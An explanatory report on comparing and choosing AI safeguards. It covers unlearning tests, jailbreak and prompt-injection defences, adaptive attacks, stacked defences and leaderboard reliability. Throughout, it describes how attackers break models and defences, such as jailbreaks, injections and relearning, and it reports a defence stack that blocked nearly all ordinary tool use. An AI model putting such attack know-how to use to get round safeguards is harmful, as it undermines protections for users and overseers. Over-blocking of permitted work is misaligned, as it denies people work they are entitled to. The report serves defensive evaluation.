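#### An upper estimate does not give the order

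The table shows accuracy on the hazardous questions for the best version from each of the eight methods. Lower is better.

| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR (Circuit Breakers) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
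| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

The best tampering and input attacks put 16 of the 28 pairs of methods in opposite orders and 11 in the same order, with one tie (tau-b = −0.18). Scores with no attack predict the order under input attacks somewhat better than tampering results do, with nine pairs reversed (tau-b = 0.33). Ranking the methods by how much accuracy rises, as in the correlations above, gives a tau-b of about 0.2 between tampering and input attacks, which is still weak.

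Many of the gaps are only one or two points. Two of the 16 reversals have a gap of at least five points under both kinds of attack, and both involve RMU. In one, RR leads RMU by six points against input attacks but trails it by nine against tampering. A developer might therefore prefer RR if the weights will stay private and RMU if they will be published.

The correlations across all 65 models may look stronger partly because the models include eight stages of training for each method. A test can distinguish early stages from late ones and still rank the finished methods poorly. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the 65 models are not independent.

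The upper estimates are also often too loose to help choose between methods. Input attacks brought RR to 28% accuracy and tampering brought it to 66%, so the upper estimate would make RR look unsafe even if no better input attack existed. Only TAR had a low upper estimate, and it impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

The evidence that tampering predicts the order under strong attack is even weaker for jailbreaks. Che and colleagues tested nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of the best input attack. Tampering success did correlate with the success of a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs, but nine models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

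Tampering attacks predict best when used alongside input attacks. When Che and colleagues predicted the worst result of any input attack from four other attacks, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. Allowing them did not consistently improve predictions of the average result. Toolkits such as *TamperBench*, which tests many tampering attacks and defences using common procedures, should make it easier to repeat this comparison on other models.

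### Better metrics for unlearning

An unlearning evaluation can also become more predictive through a better choice of metric, with no attack at all. Extraction strength measures how much of the correct answer the model must see before it completes the rest word for word:

extraction strength = 1 − (tokens the model must see / tokens in the answer)

Extraction strength is the fraction of an answer that a model can complete after seeing the beginning. If a model needs the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of a 20-token answer to complete the rest, its extraction strength is 0.75. If it needs the first 18, its extraction strength is 0.1. After unlearning, extraction strength should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

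In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) compared extraction strength with four other metrics, including ROUGE. They scored models in 24 settings (two base models × three forget-set sizes × four unlearning methods), then again after jailbreak prompts, relearning, an attempt to read the answers from the model's middle layers, and random changes to the reference answers.

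Wang and colleagues judged a metric's reliability by how closely the models' scores before and after an attack followed a straight line. If the scores followed a rising line exactly, the order of the models would stay the same. Extraction strength was the most reliable metric overall, and its advantage was clearest when the attack was relearning or reading the middle layers. ROUGE was the least reliable under relearning.

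However, models can still change order when the correlation is imperfect. The calculation also pools different base models and forget-set sizes, so a high correlation could come from differences between settings even if the methods within each setting changed order. The study is good evidence for preferring extraction strength to ROUGE, but it does not show how often extraction strength ranks two methods correctly.

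Dorna and colleagues also ranked extraction strength first among the 12 metrics they tested on a small Llama model. They scored each metric from 0 to 1 on three criteria: whether it distinguished models that had learned the forget set from those that had not, whether it stayed low after 4-bit compression, and whether it rose faster during relearning than it would in a model that had never seen the data.

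| Metric | Detecting knowledge | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Exact memorisation is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly. The truth ratio compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, and paraphrased probability is the probability of a reworded correct answer.

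The best metric depends on the attack. Paraphrased probability was the most robust to relearning but the worst of the 12 metrics at detecting knowledge. Even extraction strength scored only 0.68 for robustness to relearning, so a model with a low value after unlearning could still recover the knowledge quickly. Like the other study, this one tests whether metrics are robust, not whether they predict the order of methods.

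#### Comparing methods at equal damage

A model that can no longer write anything sensible has an extraction strength near zero, so the metric alone can put a broken model first. Wang and colleagues correct for this by blending the unlearned model with the original:

blended weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

They choose the largest α that keeps at least 90% or 95% (depending on the base model) of the original extraction strength on the retain set. They then compare how much knowledge of the forget set remains in each blended model.

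In a test that removed 5% of the TOFU data from Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent brought extraction strength close to zero on both the forget set and the retain set. After blending, its forget-set score was 0.70, the worst of six methods and close to the original model's 0.77, while NPO scored 0.11. Blending takes little compute because it requires no retraining, but the resulting order applies to the blended models rather than the ones the methods originally produced.

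#### When the cheap part of a score reverses the order

In Dorna and colleagues' results, a score that is easier to compute clearly fails to predict the full score, which combines forgetting, general ability and privacy. Developers would rarely have the reference model that the privacy part requires, which must be trained without the forget set. Leaving out the privacy part moves gradient difference from last place to first among eight methods and reverses the order of 19 of the 28 pairs (tau-b = −0.49).

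Gradient difference pushed forgetting so far that the model no longer behaved like one that had never seen the data. The forgetting score rewards this, while the privacy score penalises it. Someone who cares about privacy therefore cannot rely on the low-compute forgetting score, even for a first selection of methods.

### Predicting robustness before training

The tests that take the least compute are run on untrained neural networks. Researchers developed these "zero-cost proxies" to search for good network designs, and most need only one forward and one backward pass on a small batch of images. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested whether 15 of them could predict the robust accuracy of 6,466 image classifier designs after training.

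Individual proxies predicted less well as the attacks became stronger. Rank correlations were highest for FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, lower for PGD, and lowest for APGD, a self-adjusting version of PGD.

Combining all 15 proxies in a statistical model worked much better, as the table shows for perturbations of up to 1/255. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the model explains. It is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

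| Images and predictor | No attack | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best single proxy | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.31 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, all 15 proxies | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet16-120, all 15 proxies | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

On CIFAR-10, the best single proxy predicts ordinary accuracy well but does not predict robust accuracy under PGD or APGD at all. On ImageNet16-120, a set of smaller images, the combined prediction is better for the two harder attacks than for FGSM. Prediction therefore does not always get worse as attacks get harder.

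The combined prediction also depends on a lot of earlier computation. Lukasik and colleagues fitted it to 80% of the designs, about 5,200 networks that other researchers had already trained and attacked. The study compares network designs rather than defences, so it offers little help to someone choosing a safety method.

### Checking whether the attack works

When an attack finds no weakness in a defence, either the defence is robust or the attack is faulty. Testing the attack helps distinguish the two and can show which methods' scores in a ranking can't be trusted yet.

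#### Planting a failure for the attack to find

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes a test that builds a vulnerable copy of an image classifier. For each image, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Make some altered copies of the image well inside the perturbation limit, and others exactly at the limit.
2. Keep every layer of the classifier except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups.
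3. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the unaltered image.

Every copy at the limit is now known to fool the classifier, so a working attack should find at least one. The evaluator also tries random changes to check that the planted failures aren't too easy to find. If the defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious images, a further test checks whether the attack can deliberately trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector should fail this test.

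Of the 11 published defences whose original evaluations failed this test, nine had already been broken, and stronger attacks reported in the paper broke the other two. Failing the test was thus a correct sign of an inflated score in all 11 cases. Passing it is weaker evidence, because an attack may find the planted failures and still miss real ones. The standard version of the test also requires a classifier with a simple last layer, so language model defences would need a different version.

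#### Warning signs during the attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for trouble while a gradient-based attack is running. Their six indicators are:

- the gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it
- tiny changes to the image make the loss jump about
- the attack finds a fooling image along the way but returns a later one that does not work
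- the loss is still improving when the attack stops
- the attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defended one
- the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation

Each indicator suggests a fix, such as running more steps, averaging gradients or changing the loss. Most of them use information from the attack, and the checks that take more compute need only about ten images.

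Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defences that they expected to be less robust than the original attacks suggested. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images under the original attack, two versions of APGD, and an attack repaired using the indicators.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy loss | APGD, DLR loss | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
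| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

At least one indicator gave a warning for each of the original attacks on the seven defences. None did for an adversarially trained classifier, which had a robust accuracy of 48%. Five of the seven defences had originally scored above 48%, but all seven scored far below it once the attacks were repaired. The defences use different datasets, so this is not a like-for-like ranking, but the warnings did separate the inflated scores from the sound one.

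Neither version of APGD could replace the indicators. The cross-entropy version failed completely on defensive distillation, and the DLR version left Turning a Weakness into a Strength at 68% robust accuracy. The two versions ranked these two defences in opposite orders, although both defences had almost no real robustness. The DLR version badly overstated the robustness of two of the seven defences, although it had looked like an excellent quick test in Croce and Hein's results.

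The indicators can also give warnings about classifiers whose scores are fairly reliable. Pintor and colleagues tested six more robust models, and the last indicator gave a warning for all of them, which they take as a sign that the evaluations are unreliable. One of the six is adversarial training with extra unlabelled images, which had the best AutoAttack score among Croce and Hein's 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers. A warning does not show how far a score will fall, so it is a reason to retest a method but not to reject it.

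Pintor and colleagues point out that a lack of warnings does not prove robustness either. The indicators detect known ways that gradient-based attacks fail, so a different attack might still succeed.

### Running a short version of the strong attack

A short adaptive search partly avoids the problem of predicting one kind of attack from another. For image classifiers with usable gradients, Scionis and colleagues' 4,000-query search gave almost the same order as their 12,000-query search. In prompt injection, *AutoDojo*'s search did nearly as well against PIGuard after two rounds as after six, but a test on one defence can't show whether two rounds would rank several defences in the same order as six.

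A short search can miss a weakness that a better attacker would find, as happened with MetaSecAlign, so it is safer for rejecting weak methods than for choosing between the best ones.

### Costs and uses of each test

The table compares the tests by what the evidence supports. "Order" means that a study compared rankings directly.

| Test | Cost | What it was shown to predict | Tested on | Where it misleads |
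|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | About 1 second per request | Order under six generic jailbreak attacks (tau 0.83) | 33 open-weight models | Very robust models, added guards, small request sets |
| Embedding-space attack | About 5 seconds per request, plus access to weights | Order under the same attacks, and the size of ASR better than direct prompting | The same models | Attacks adapted to a defence |
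| Prefilling | About 1 second per request | The same order, but less well | The same models | Close comparisons between models |
| Pruning or unrelated fine-tuning | 224 forward passes, or up to 16 forward and backward passes | Some of the variation in input-attack success | 65 unlearned models | Ranking finished methods; no clear link on nine jailbreak models |
| Fine-tuning on the removed subject | Up to 16 forward and backward passes | An upper estimate for input attacks on 64 of 65 models | The same unlearned models | Treating the upper estimate as a ranking |
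| Extraction strength | No attack, but needs correct answers | Its own value after several attacks, better than other metrics | Unlearning on TOFU | Broken models, and knowledge that returns quickly |
| Zero-cost proxies | One pass each; thousands of trained networks for the combined version | Robust accuracy, when combined | 6,466 image classifier designs | Single proxies under harder attacks; choosing defences |
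| Planted failures | A new last layer and an attack run per image | Inflated scores in all 11 cases that failed | 13 image classifier defences | Treating a pass as proof of robustness |
| Failure indicators | Mostly by-products of the attack | Inflated scores for seven defences | Mainly image classifiers | Warnings on fairly reliable scores; unknown kinds of failure |
| Short adaptive search | A fraction of the full search | Order under a longer search of the same kind | 30 image classifiers | Stronger attackers and different kinds of attack |

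## Choosing a safeguard to deploy

A team choosing a safeguard rarely has the resources to attack every candidate as hard as a determined attacker would. It can reject the clearly bad ones after quick tests, put most of its effort into testing the rest, and then weigh each remaining safeguard's attack success rate (ASR) against the useful work it prevents. Developers' published results are a poor substitute for this testing because they use different attacks, budgets and measures.

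The worked examples use *AutoDojo*'s results for prompt injection defences on GPT-4o-mini, unless they name another model.

### State the attacker and the harm

The team first writes down who might attack, what they know and can access, how many tries they get, and what harm a successful attack would do. For a banking assistant, the attacker might be anyone who can send the customer a bill, and the harm might be a payment to the wrong account. The team also sets the minimum share of ordinary tasks that the agent must still complete.

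This step fails if the description is too vague to rule anything out. The usual sign is that testers break a safeguard and the team then argues about whether the attack counts.

### Discard the clearly worse candidates

Static tests are safest for rejecting candidates whose ASR is far above that of a fully tested alternative. If the team had already fully tested DRIFT and found an adaptive ASR of 6.4%, it could reject the reminder, spotlighting and PromptGuard, whose static ASRs are all 39% or more. The other candidates' static ASRs are too close to DRIFT's 6.4% to reject them on this basis.

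Keeping a fixed number of top scorers is riskier. A team that kept only the three defences with the lowest static ASRs (CaMeL, PIGuard and DRIFT) would discard ROPE, which has the second-lowest adaptive ASR of the ten. A cut-off that falls between candidates only a few test cases apart is a warning sign.

The team also discards candidates that prevent too much ordinary work. With no defence, the agent completed 66.7% of 57 ordinary tasks. If the team requires a completion rate of at least 50%, CaMeL clearly fails at 26.3%. PIGuard's rate was 43.9%, but its 95% interval runs from 32% to 57%, so it is less certain that PIGuard fails.

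The tasks used to test a safeguard must resemble the agent's real work. An agent protected by Progent completed 63.2% of ordinary tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark but only 6.7% on the more open-ended AgentDyn, where the undefended agent completed 46.7%. When scores on two sets of ordinary tasks differ this much, neither reliably predicts performance on a third.

### Attack every survivor equally hard

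Each remaining candidate gets the same test cases, base model, judge, number of tries and hours of the testers' time. The attacker gets a full description of how each defence works.

Describing a safeguard to an automated attacker can make the attacker less effective, as happened when *AutoDojo*'s search received PIGuard's scores. A sign of this is that the attack success rate (ASR) falls when the attacker is given more information. To avoid the problem, the team can run the search with and without the description and count a case as a successful attack if either run succeeds, as long as it tests every candidate safeguard both ways.

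A budget that suits one kind of attack may be too small for another. *AutoDojo* first allowed two attackers trained by reinforcement learning as many tries as its own search. With the longer training schedules that their developers had published, both attackers did better against nearly every defence. If the ASR jumps when the budget grows, the first test was too short.

Teams may also save money by running adaptive attacks on fewer cases. He et al. did this with cases that looked vulnerable. Testing every candidate on the same random sample would be less likely to favour one defence by accident.

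### Add human testers

People can find weaknesses that automated attacks miss, as the human jailbreaks of LAT showed. Each tester should spend the same time on every candidate and test them in random order, because testers improve with practice. If testers tend to break the last candidate fastest, whichever it is, practice is probably affecting the ranking.

The team should record how many attempts failed as well as how long the successful ones took, because ranking by time alone would have put LAT ahead of RR.

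### Stop when more effort no longer changes the choice

After testing all candidates equally, the team can spend its remaining effort on the leader, the safeguard with the lowest attack success rate (ASR). If the team keeps every successful attack, further search cannot lower a candidate's ASR. A leader that still has the lowest ASR after extra attacks would therefore also have won if the others had faced them too. If the leader falls behind, the team gives the new leader the same extra testing.

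DRIFT's attack success rate under adaptive attacks, for example, would have to rise from 6.4% to more than 28.0% for PIGuard to rank above it. Testing PIGuard against more attacks would only widen the gap.

A flat overall ASR may mean that the search is stuck or that ASR is still rising in one category. In *AutoDojo*'s longer search against PIGuard, overall ASR rose little after round six. ASR had stopped rising on Banking and Slack by then, but the search found most of its successful attacks on Travel after round six. Before stopping the search, the team should check each category separately and try at least one different kind of attack.

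### Test again after every change

A new model, defence version or set of tools can change an evaluation's result. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

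Rerunning old attacks can reveal old weaknesses that have returned, but they are now a static test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both rerunning known jailbreaks and running new rounds of automated attacks. If a new version blocks every old attack but fails against new ones, the developer may have patched the examples without fixing the weakness.

Better attacks can also make a result outdated even if the product has not changed. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These jailbreaks are universal, meaning they work across many kinds of harmful request. Any earlier estimate of how long such a system would resist attack had to be rechecked.

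### How the mix of attackers changes the choice

The choice between PIGuard and DRIFT depends on how many attackers adapt. If p is the share of attacks that are adaptive, the expected ASRs, in percent, are:

PIGuard = 0.0 × (1 − p) + 28.0 × p = 28p

DRIFT = 2.6 × (1 − p) + 6.4 × p = 2.6 + 3.8p

PIGuard and DRIFT have the same expected ASR when the share of attacks that are adaptive, p, is 2.6/24.2, or about 11%. PIGuard's expected ASR is lower if 5% of attacks are adaptive (1.4% versus 2.8%), while DRIFT's is lower if 20% are (3.4% versus 5.6%).

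This threshold is uncertain. DRIFT's static ASR comes from only ten successful attacks in 389 cases, so its 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 4.7%. That alone would put the threshold between about 6% and 18%.

It also depends on the model:

| Model | PIGuard, static | PIGuard, adaptive | DRIFT, static | DRIFT, adaptive | DRIFT has the lower ASR when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 11% |
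| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 0.0% | 10.5% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% | 3.9% | 9.0% | Never |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.5% | Never |

The gap under adaptive attack is only three cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 but is larger than noise on Gemini-2.5-Flash. A team that chose DRIFT for GPT-4o-mini and then switched to Gemini-2.5-Flash would have the defence with the higher attack success rate, whatever the mix of attackers. It might still prefer DRIFT, because with that model the agent completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks under DRIFT and 33.3% under PIGuard.

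#### When adaptive attacks do more harm

Someone who adapts an attack to a particular defence may also be after something more valuable. If a successful adaptive attack does h times as much harm as a successful static one, DRIFT has the lower expected harm when:

p > 2.6 / (2.6 + 21.6h)

If the harms are equal, h is 1 and the threshold is again 11%. If adaptive attacks do ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1.2%.

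#### Why a fixed mix is unsafe

These calculations assume that attackers ignore the team's choice. But choosing PIGuard gives attackers a much stronger reason to adapt, because switching from static to adaptive attacks gains them 28 points against PIGuard and only 3.8 against DRIFT.

Suppose that 5% of attacks are adaptive if the team deploys DRIFT, and 20% are adaptive if it deploys PIGuard. DRIFT's expected ASR is then 2.8%, and PIGuard's is 5.6%. If the team had measured the mix before choosing and found that 5% of attacks were adaptive, it would have expected PIGuard to have the lower ASR.

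Attackers may not need to adapt their attacks themselves. *AutoDojo* released a library of injections that its search had developed against particular defences and models. Anyone can copy a published attack, so one that once took skill can become easy to carry out.

### Weighing security against lost work

A safeguard that stops the agent from working has a cost even when nobody attacks. One simple way to combine the two is:

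net value per run = share of tasks completed − k × ASR

Here k is the share of runs that face an attack, multiplied by the harm of one successful attack. The formula measures harm in completed tasks, so a harm of 1,000 cancels out the benefit of 1,000 completed tasks. It leaves out the extra tasks that fail during attacks, which matters little if attacks are rare.

The table uses the higher of each defence's static and adaptive ASRs, since an attacker can choose either type of attack. The last column compares all ten defences and using no defence.

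| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Higher ASR | Best choice when k is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 68.4% | 40.4% | Below about 0.16 |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | About 0.16 to 2 |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | About 2 to 5 |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | Never |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 28.0% | Never |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | Above about 5 |

If one run in 1,000 is attacked, CaMeL is the best choice only when the harm from a successful attack outweighs the benefit of about 5,000 completed tasks. That could easily be true of an agent that moves large sums of money, but probably not of one that books restaurants.

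DRIFT drops out because ROPE has the same ASR and completes more tasks. PIGuard drops out because ROPE is better on both measures.

This comparison gives only weak evidence for choosing between Progent and ROPE, since they differ by just two ordinary tasks and seven successful attacks. The gap is wider on AgentDyn, where the agent completed 43.3% of ordinary tasks with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent, and ROPE also had the lower ASR. ROPE is the better choice for a team whose agent does open-ended work like AgentDyn's tasks.

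### Ranking by the worst case or by the likely attacker

Some evaluators would rank safeguards only by how they perform against the strongest attack, because the team does not control who attacks, and attackers act after seeing what the team has deployed. *AutoDojo* applies this argument to detectors retrained on its own injections, since an attacker can rerun the search against the new detector. Under this ranking, PIGuard's 0.0% static ASR would not count in its favor.

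Others would give some credit to filters that stop only unsophisticated attackers. If most attackers copy old attacks and give up when those fail, such a filter prevents harm. It also leaves fewer incidents to investigate.

A ranking based only on the worst case can also fail to separate products. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so ranking those systems by whether an expert can break them would produce a tie. But its testers needed about 40 times as long to find a biological misuse jailbreak in one system as in another released six months earlier, and the extra time would stop some attackers.

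The disagreement is mostly about whether attackers persist after a simple attack fails. A team that doesn't know whether its attackers would persist should rank safeguards by how well they withstand the strongest attack that the attacker in its threat model could carry out, including attacks copied from others. It can then consider adding a filter to the top-ranked safeguard. The filter's net benefit is the harm it prevents from attacks that the safeguard would have let through, minus the ordinary work it blocks.

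Developers increasingly combine safeguards in this way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, with safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. The team has to test whether a particular combination helps.

### Stacking several defences

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of combined prompt injection defences. It tested 13 defences in 65 arrangements of one to four defences each, plus an agent with no defence. The main tests used AgentDojo and Gemini-2.5-Flash, with 40 ordinary runs and 240 attacked runs per arrangement.

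The researchers then wrote attacks for three complete stacks, using knowledge of each defence and the order in which the defences ran. They tested each stack against 100 of these attacks and replayed the same attacks on an agent with no defence.

| Stack | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, attacks on the whole stack | Same attacks with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters + ToolFilter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
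| TaskShield + CommandSans | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| Spotlighting + PromptArmor + TaskShield + CommandSans | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

Delimiters mark where outside text begins and ends, and ToolFilter limits which tools the agent can use. TaskShield checks proposed tool calls, while CommandSans and PromptArmor clean suspicious text.

The stacks' attack success rates differ by no more than noise under either kind of attack, so adding more defences gave no measurable protection. The stacks do differ in utility. The undefended agent completed 80.0% of ordinary tasks, and Delimiters and ToolFilter barely reduced that, but the four-defence stack completed only two of 40.

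The four-defence stack scored 0.0% under fixed attacks partly because the agent could not act. In those 240 runs, it never used a tool that could change anything, even when the user's task required it.

Each stack also faced different attacks, so the 8.0% and 11.0% are not directly comparable. Against an undefended agent, the attacks used on the TaskShield and CommandSans stack were much more effective than those used on the other two. That stack reduced the ASR of its attacks by three quarters, while the other two reduced theirs by about half. Running all three sets of attacks on all three stacks would make the comparison fairer.

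An automated search with up to five tries per task also broke every stack, succeeding on one of the eight or ten tasks tested on each. These samples are far too small to rank the stacks, but they confirm that a stack could score near zero under fixed attacks and still be insecure.

#### Why stacks lose so much utility

Chen and colleagues examined all 38 ordinary tasks that the four-defence stack failed. In 30 of them, the stack failed because its defences interfered with each other. For example, a cleaner might remove the evidence that TaskShield needed to approve a tool call.

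One repair, which recorded where cleaned text had come from, raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 5.0% to 35.0%, while the attack success rate under fixed attacks stayed at 0.0%. An attacker may also be able to exploit the repaired stack's added capabilities. Chen and colleagues recommend rerunning both fixed and adaptive tests after any such change.

A stack of defences can also be too slow to deploy. An ordinary task took an average of 935 seconds with TaskShield and CommandSans together, compared with 23 seconds with Delimiters and ToolFilter and 15 seconds with no defence.

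The effect on ordinary tasks also varies by model. Combining Delimiters with ToolFilter lowered their completion rate by 2.5 percentage points on Gemini-2.5-Flash but by 15 points on both Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A team should therefore test each combination as a new safeguard, on the model it will use.

### What developers and AISI report

Many teams choose between products whose developers have already combined several safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, describes a model trained to refuse, classifiers that check for misuse, and later detection of abuse. A published test may cover all of these layers or only one.

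#### OpenAI

OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards it uses in production. The static test favours the new model because automated attackers wrote its fixed prompts to break earlier GPT models. Training on similar attacks could also inflate the model's score. OpenAI reduces this bias by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it did not use to produce training data.

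Its adaptive test uses attackers that hold a conversation and change tactics. The model passes only if it resists every attempt in a budget of n. This test is closer to what a buyer needs, and Astra did better on it than earlier OpenAI models, but the attackers come from OpenAI's internal testing.

For prompt injection, OpenAI reports results from its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, and from the security company Gray Swan. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded on 3.77% of queries against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.21% against Astra. In Gray Swan's test, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

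The first result looks like an 18-fold improvement and the second like a threefold one. The two results are counted differently, and a rate of 0.21% per query would become about 3% over 15 independent attempts. OpenAI also trained Astra using the GPT-Red approach, so the internal test may overstate the model's robustness. Gray Swan's result is more useful to an outsider, though its 1,810 curated attacks are a fixed set, so it may understate what an attacker who adapts to Astra could do.

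#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Anthropic ran its tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, as OpenAI did with its jailbreak tests.

According to the card, Anthropic temporarily set its cyber classifiers to allow a wider margin of safety against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms. A buyer who measures utility or robustness now may get a different result once Anthropic narrows that margin.

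Anthropic reports some tests of complete products. *Prompt injection defenses* compares two versions of the company's browser extension against the same adaptive attacker, which tries and combines many known techniques. This is a good way to check whether an update helped, but the comparison doesn't include a competitor's extension.

#### Whether the figures allow comparison between products

Gray Swan's test comes closest to a common measure. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% over 15 attempts, compared with 8.5% for Astra. A buyer would have to confirm that both models faced the same attacks, in the same kinds of task and with equivalent safeguards on, before treating this as a ranking.

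The same article reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%. OpenAI's figures cover different tests.

OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its own system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change. It reruns older models on the current tests instead, so comparisons within one card are more reliable.

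AISI tests several companies' systems, so it could in principle provide a neutral comparison. But it publicly describes the pair behind the 40-fold difference only as two leading systems. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time increased from minutes to several hours and that protection still varies across companies. A buyer can't rank the companies from this information. The buyer also can't compare those hours with the six that AISI spent on GPT-5.5, because the two tests covered different harms.

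## Leaderboards and publication incentives

If a leaderboard uses one fixed attack, a method can rank higher either by becoming more robust or just by making that attack fail. RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard for image classifiers, makes the latter harder by restricting entries and lowering a score when another attack proves stronger than its standard one. Other attacks have lowered 20 of the 137 scores on two of its lists, five of them by more than two percentage points. Jailbreak and prompt injection research has no equally reliable standard attack, and developers mostly test their own defences. Outsiders now retest those defences more often than researchers expected in early 2025, but many retests use weak attackers.

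### Why the top of a leaderboard is least reliable

A developer who tries many versions of a classifier and submits the best scorer selects partly for failures that the attack missed, even without meaning to. If true robustness and missed failures are independent and normally distributed across entries, the expected true lead of one entry over another is:

expected true lead = measured lead × V / (V + W)

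Here V is the variance of true robustness among the entries and W is the variance of the missed failures. If the standard deviation is 10 points for true robustness and 2 points for missed failures, about 96% of a measured lead is real. Among the leaders, true robustness may have a standard deviation of only 1 point, and then only 20% of a lead is real. An attack that ranks the whole field well can therefore be unreliable for identifying the best entry.

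### RobustBench's rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes faults in several earlier attempts at a common ranking. Two NeurIPS competitions captured the best defences only as of their deadlines. DEEPSEC, a benchmark of many attacks and defences, reported averages over attacks instead of the worst case. RobustML collected developers' claims and outsiders' attacks but ran no attacks of its own, and outsiders did not contribute often enough.

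Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. They exclude three kinds of classifier because no standard attack evaluates them reliably:

- those whose gradients are generally zero
- those that make random choices when classifying an image
- those that solve an optimisation problem for each image

They accept that this may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear. Developers must also publish a paper and share the model's checkpoint (its saved weights), though not necessarily with the public. A score without a checkpoint can be listed temporarily as unverified.

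An entry's "best known" robust accuracy is the lowest result from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation. The leaderboard ranks entries by this figure, so one successful adaptive attack can move an entry down. AutoAttack also gives a warning when its black-box attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level its white-box attacks reached. This happened with a k-Winners-Take-All classifier, and running the black-box attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered its robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

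### How often other attacks changed a score

In April 2026, RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list had 99 entries, and 16 had a best known score below their AutoAttack score. Twelve of these lower scores came from the developers' own evaluations and were at most 0.4 points below the AutoAttack score. The other four were 2.2 to 11.1 points below it. On the list for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, four of 38 entries had a best known score below their AutoAttack score, one of them by more than 2 points.

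Ranking the CIFAR-10 entries by best known score instead of AutoAttack score reverses only 17 of 4,851 pairs. However, 16 of those reversals involve three entries near the top, and the first-ranked method changes on both lists.

Those three entries and the one with the large correction on CIFAR-100 each add a component to a classifier that is also on the leaderboard. The table compares each entry with its base model.

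| Added component | Images | Base model, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another base model | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

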